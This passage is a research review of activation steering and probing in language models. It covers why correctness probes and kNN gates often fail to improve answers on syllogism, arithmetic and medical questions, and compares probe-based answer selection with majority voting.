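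A stronger test would keep every argument with "all" in all three sentences out of training and test only on those. "All A are B; all B are C; therefore all A are C" is valid, while "all A are B; all C are B; therefore all A are C" isn't. A gate that had learned only about words like "all" and "no" would classify both the same way, and would score 50% if half of the test problems were valid. If a linear gate scored 90%, and a text classifier trained on the same labels did much worse, the gate would be unlikely to have learned only a table of which combinations of those words are valid.

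These checks require no steering. With saved activations, an experimenter can retrain the gate in minutes with fewer examples, random labels or missing forms. Only the untrained baseline requires running a language model again.

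## Answers that can be read but not steered into the output

In the syllogism studies, the model's output usually matched the gate's prediction. In several other studies, a probe found relevant information in the activations, but steering didn't improve the model's answers. These failures are weaker evidence against gated steering if the probe detected only that the model was about to make a mistake, because knowing that doesn't necessarily reveal the right answer.

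### A K-CAST gate that almost never closed

In *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Cho and Kweon (2026) tested K-CAST on questions about logical fallacies. K-CAST is the kNN-gated method that had improved one model's accuracy on syllogisms by almost 15 points. Each question had four options, and they measured the margin by which Qwen3-8B and Llama 2 7B favoured the valid one.

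Cho and Kweon's kNN gate stored activations from short conclusions that either did or didn't follow from their premises. It separated the two kinds of reference text with a score of 0.88, but on the questions it fired on 98% of tokens, so it was practically the same as static steering. The margin fell from 3.96 to 0.74 in Qwen3 and from 4.87 to 4.00 in Llama 2. Cho and Kweon attribute the failure to the mismatch between the short reference sentences and the text of the questions. A gate that makes the same decision 98% of the time can supply at most about 0.14 bits of information per decision.

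The gate in this experiment decides at each token whether to steer, whereas the original K-CAST always steers and its gate sets the sign for each problem. Setting the sign wouldn't have helped here, because the vote came out the same way on 98% of tokens and nearly all of them would have had the same sign. The experiment didn't replicate the original, though, because its stored examples and test problems had different formats. The gate also didn't read the answer, since a verdict of "valid" or "invalid" doesn't pick out one of four options.

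The materials also make the result hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini wrote the valid conclusions, while the invalid ones came from an existing dataset, so the gate may have learned to recognise a writing style. Another language model checked a sample of the supposedly valid conclusions and accepted only 28% as strictly valid. The unsteered Qwen3 chose correctly only 32% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. It reached 87% on questions of the same type in another part of the study, where it reasoned in writing.

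In a separate experiment without a gate, Cho and Kweon steered along the direction of a linear probe that detected validity with 82% accuracy. At the highest strength, the margin fell from 3.96 to 2.40 in Qwen3 and from 4.85 to 1.85 in Llama 2. A random vector of the same length lowered it to 2.13 in Qwen3 and 1.80 in Llama 2. They conclude that the validity direction can be read but gives no control over the model's logical behaviour.

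A fixed vector could hardly have done better on these questions, even if it represented validity perfectly. In the linear account, for each of the letters A to D, the vector adds the same amount to the logit on every question. The correct letter changes from question to question, so these additions cannot consistently favour it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a vector could do if its sign depended on a predicted answer.

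Cho and Kweon got one positive result, on yes/no syllogisms whose format matched the reference texts. Removing the direction for believability from the activations raised Qwen3's accuracy from 97.5% to 100%, which was one more correct answer on a 40-problem test set. Llama 2 answered "no" to every problem and stayed at 50%. Cho and Kweon infer that no steering can help a model that lacks the ability. But a gate that reads the answer could raise such a model's accuracy by pushing it to "yes" on valid problems, much as centroid steering did for Llama 3.1 8B.

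They also rebuilt LCF, a method that trains small networks to split an activation into "content" and "logic" and then moves the logic part towards valid arguments. The margin rose from 6.11 to 7.83 in Qwen3, which could easily be chance (p = 0.56), but fell from 10.50 to 2.44 in Llama 2 and from 14.20 to 3.23 in Mistral 7B. LCF's inventors never released their code, so the rebuilt version may differ from the original.

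### Detecting an error without knowing the answer

A small experiment on addition shows the difference between detecting an error and identifying the correct answer. *Vanilla Steering for LLM Arithmetic*, a personal project page, describes a test of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which gets about 87% of five-digit additions wrong. A linear probe at layer 4 perfectly separated the problems the model would get right from those it would get wrong (AUROC 1.0), yet steering along such directions flipped at most 9.8% of the answers.

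Adding the correct digit's output vector at the last layer fixed every answer when the vector was scaled up enough. Because someone has to supply the correct digit each time, this is equivalent to using a gate that reads the answer with 100% accuracy. The probe could only flag a problem, which is far too little information to specify a five-digit sum.

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) found a similar gap when Llama 3.1 8B answered medical exam questions by reasoning in writing and then choosing a letter. The study focuses on "overthinking", meaning a wrong answer to a question that the model gets right in at least six of ten attempts. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, not much better than the 66.7% from always guessing the more common kind. Another probe, at layer 21, predicted whether an answer was correct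 with an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions.

Liu tried 29 settings of fixed steering, mostly on 1,273 questions. Accuracy changed by −12.1 to +1.8 points, and none of the gains was statistically significant. The vectors did change 38 to 56% of the model's answers in three conditions that Liu examined more closely. The same code could make the model refuse more requests, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the lack of significant gains.

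In a smaller test on 300 questions, a probe at layer 16 gated the steering by estimating, at each token, the probability that the model's answer would be correct.

| Steering | Change in accuracy (points) | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every token | −8.0 | 39 | 63 |
| When the estimate is below 0.5 | −3.0 | 37 | 46 |
| When the estimate is below 0.3 | +1.3 | 35 | 31 |
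| Strength scaled by the estimate | +2.7 | 45 | 37 |
| Along the probe's direction, below 0.5 | +0.3 | 38 | 37 |

None of the gated versions differed reliably from no steering. With this many answers changing in both directions, the standard error is about three points, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The gate also had the same problem as Cho and Kweon's. Liu trained the probe on the last token of finished responses but applied it to every token along the way. Its estimates were below 0.5 for 93% of those tokens, and even with the stricter threshold of 0.3, the gate steered 61% of them. In both studies, the gate worked on the kind of text it was trained on but was nearly constant on other text. An experimenter can catch this before steering by counting how often the gate fires on the real task.

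Only a learned, non-linear edit gave a significant gain. Liu trained a small network to move the activations of overthinking responses towards the average for correct ones. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points (p = 0.025), as the edit corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct ones wrong. Unlike a fixed vector, the network can change each activation differently. The result needs replicating because the unsteered model's accuracy varied between 64.0% and 67.4% from run to run.

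Two other studies looked for a direction that would make reasoning more accurate in general. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) used Ouro-RLTT, which runs its 48 layers four times for every token. A probe on the activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic questions, before the model had stated any answer, predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. Predicting this from the model's confidence in its tokens gave an AUROC of only 0.515.

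The probe was probably detecting partly how difficult the question was. But in 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, it scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens of text did about as well, so the information was also available in the text.

Kirin then tried seven ways to choose a steering direction, including the probe's weights, a difference of means, the gradient of a probe's score, and small networks trained to make correct answers more likely. None consistently improved the answers. One network, trained by reinforcement learning, earned more reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. The tests were small, and the directions came from older probes, not the one that scored 0.758.

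Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a model with only 3 million parameters on an arithmetic game in which it combines six numbers to reach a target and can back out of dead ends. Probes predicted the final outcome with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 near the end of the solution, when much of the outcome was already decided. The researchers steered either a few attention heads or all of them, using vectors from three sources. In the best case, a vector optimised to make correct final answers more likely fixed 5 of 256 answers and spoiled 3. A difference of means fixed 5 and spoiled 4, and steering all heads with probe weights fixed 3 and spoiled 7.

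All these signals indicate whether an answer is right. That reveals the right answer only when the question is yes/no, and none of these tasks used yes/no questions. The failures are therefore weak evidence about answer-reading gates on yes/no tasks. They are stronger evidence against the idea that steering towards "correctness" will generally make a model use what it knows.

### Reading the answer the model is about to give

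Steering works much better along a direction that predicts the model's own answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five Gemma and Qwen models on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They read the activation just before the model began its written reasoning. Their probe was the difference between the mean activation for questions the model later answered "yes" and the mean for those it answered "no", whether or not the answers were correct.

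The probes predicted the models' upcoming answers with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 on historical anachronisms and social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 on sport, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning helped most on logical deduction, raising Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% to 89.6%, which suggests that the models often worked out the answer while writing.

Cox and colleagues then added or subtracted the probe direction throughout the response. This often flipped the answer, and more often than perpendicular vectors of the same length did. The perpendicular vectors flipped up to about half of the answers, as one would expect if they reduced the model to guessing. Neither kind of vector flipped many answers in one reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering.

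Steering sometimes changed the written reasoning to match the new answer. A model steered towards "yes" wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about him was plausible. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the conclusion no longer followed from them. If an answer-reading gate predicts wrongly, steering could therefore produce both a wrong answer and a faulty argument for it.

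This experiment shows that steering can change the model's answers, but not that it can improve them. Cox and colleagues steered only questions that the model had answered correctly, so every flipped answer was wrong. They also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so the vector may have acted partly on the answer itself. The vector can't simply have favoured one letter, though, because they randomised which letter meant "yes".

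A probe that predicts the answer a model is about to give can't raise accuracy by itself. If the model is right on 80 of 100 questions, a perfect probe of its answers is also right on 80, and steering towards the probe's predictions changes nothing. A probe trained on the correct labels may partly detect the model's upcoming answer too, and would score 80% if it detected nothing else. To find out whether it detects anything more, one has to score it on the questions the model gets wrong.

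Even without those scores, the published accuracies give a minimum. If the probe is right with frequency A_g and the model with frequency a, the probe can't be right on more than all of the model's correct answers, so

share of the model's errors on which the probe is right ≥ (A_g − a)/(1 − a)

The minimum for Maraia and colleagues' validity probes on English syllogisms is 80% for Llama 3.1 8B and 88% for Qwen 2.5 7B, if the probe and model accuracies cover the same problems. These gates clearly weren't just detecting the answer the model was about to give, but they may have computed validity themselves from the form of the argument.

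Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained separate probes for the model's answer and the correct one. The probes predicted the first digit of the result, using 800 three-digit addition problems, half of which Gemma 2 2B got wrong. In the late layers, both kinds of probe were over 90% accurate. A probe that only read the model's own answer would have scored about 50% on the correct digit.

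Sun and colleagues then tested whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, other probes could read each digit of the two numbers with 88 to 100% accuracy, but probes for the sum became accurate only in much later layers. If a probe could add from the digits alone, it should have succeeded at layer 5. They conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result that the model has computed but doesn't fully use. This comparison between layers is better evidence for an unused answer than high probe accuracy alone, though the probe may still do some of the computation.

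### Where the signal gets lost

Even a suitable direction may have no effect on the output if later layers undo the change. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering with a probe's weights at one layer didn't change the model's behaviour. Probes at later layers showed that the effect was present at first but faded within a few layers. Steering at a range of layers instead made the effect last to the output. A correct gate can therefore have low steering efficiency because its vector is applied at too few layers.

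A probe can also read information in a form that the model's output layer doesn't use. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* compared a non-linear probe with the model's output layer, applied directly to activations from earlier layers. On geography prompts, the probe found the right token every time and the output layer found it 28% of the time. Depending on the type of prompt, the output layer found the right token on 47 to 95% of the prompts the model answered correctly, but on at most 17% of those the model got wrong. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because the model's answer comes from the same output layer.

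Liu ran a similar test on the overthinking direction. The tokens it favoured most included "Knight" and "Engel", and none at the main layer related to medicine or correctness. Removing the direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect on average. The direction therefore overlaps with something the model uses to answer the questions, which may be why steering along it spoils so many answers.

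### Using the probe without steering

When a correct-answer probe's label is the whole answer, the label can be output directly, without steering. On the balanced additions, printing the predicted digit would have raised first-digit accuracy from 50% to over 90%, though a calculator would be more accurate still. Printing that digit would supply only the start of the sum, so the remaining digits would have to come from another source.

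An error signal can instead be used to trigger a retry. Sun and colleagues used their probes to flag doubtful steps in word problems that required only addition, then prompted the model to redo them. This corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps without making any correct steps wrong. About half the steps were correct to begin with, so accuracy would have risen from about 50% to at most 56%.

Asking a model again without such a signal can lower its accuracy. When Liu had Llama criticise and revise its own answers to all the medical questions, it corrected 133 wrong answers but made 208 correct ones wrong, and accuracy fell by 5.9 points. The two tasks are very different, but the comparison suggests that a probe may help protect answers that are already right.

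A probe can also choose among several sampled answers by picking the one it scores highest. The usual alternative is to take the most common answer, which requires no labelled data. The table compares the two methods on Liu's medical questions, with 10 samples per question from Llama 3.1 8B, and on three sets of factual questions in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), with 32 samples per question from Qwen3-14B. The last column gives the share of questions with at least one correct sample. All figures are percentages.

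| Questions | Majority vote | Probe's choice | At least one sample right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 72.7 | 70.7 | 94.2 |
| TriviaQA | 77.1 | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| EntityQuestions | 30.6 | 31.5 | 44.7 |
| NQ-open | 49.2 | 45.8 | 69.5 |

On the medical questions, majority voting gained 7.4 points over a single answer, and choosing an answer with the probe gained 5.3. Steering never gained nearly as much, but it needed only one response per question instead of ten. With three samples, the probe scored 70.6% and majority voting 69.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The probe does about as well as voting, and both leave many correct samples unused.

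Simple features of the text can also identify correct answers about as well as a probe. Kirin had a probe pick from four already generated answers to each of 39 logic questions. It chose correctly 34 times, while random choice would be expected to get 23. But a selector that used only features such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line was right 35 times. In a second test, which excluded unfinished answers, the probe was right on 27 of 32 questions and the simple selector on 24, too small a difference to show that the probe was better.

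The probe was more useful for deciding when to withhold an answer, which doesn't require the model to change it. When Kirin kept the 70% of answers that the probe scored highest, 92.6% of them were correct, compared with 88.4% when it selected answers using simple text features. Liu kept the 60% of medical answers that the layer-21 probe rated highest, which raised accuracy by 5.5 points to 72.3%.

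A probe that selects from samples can't choose an answer the model never produces, a limit that steering might overcome. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) had three models each generate 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a particular book. They trained a linear probe to judge from the activations whether a proposed answer was correct. Picking the answer with the highest score improved accuracy by a relative 12% over the model's most probable continuation.

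For 56% of the questions, however, none of the 1,000 answers was right. Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the list, and for 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong one. This is good evidence that a model can recognise an answer it practically never gives. But the probe could rank the correct answer only after someone had supplied it. A steering vector that is the same for every question can't supply the answer, so the model would still have to produce it.
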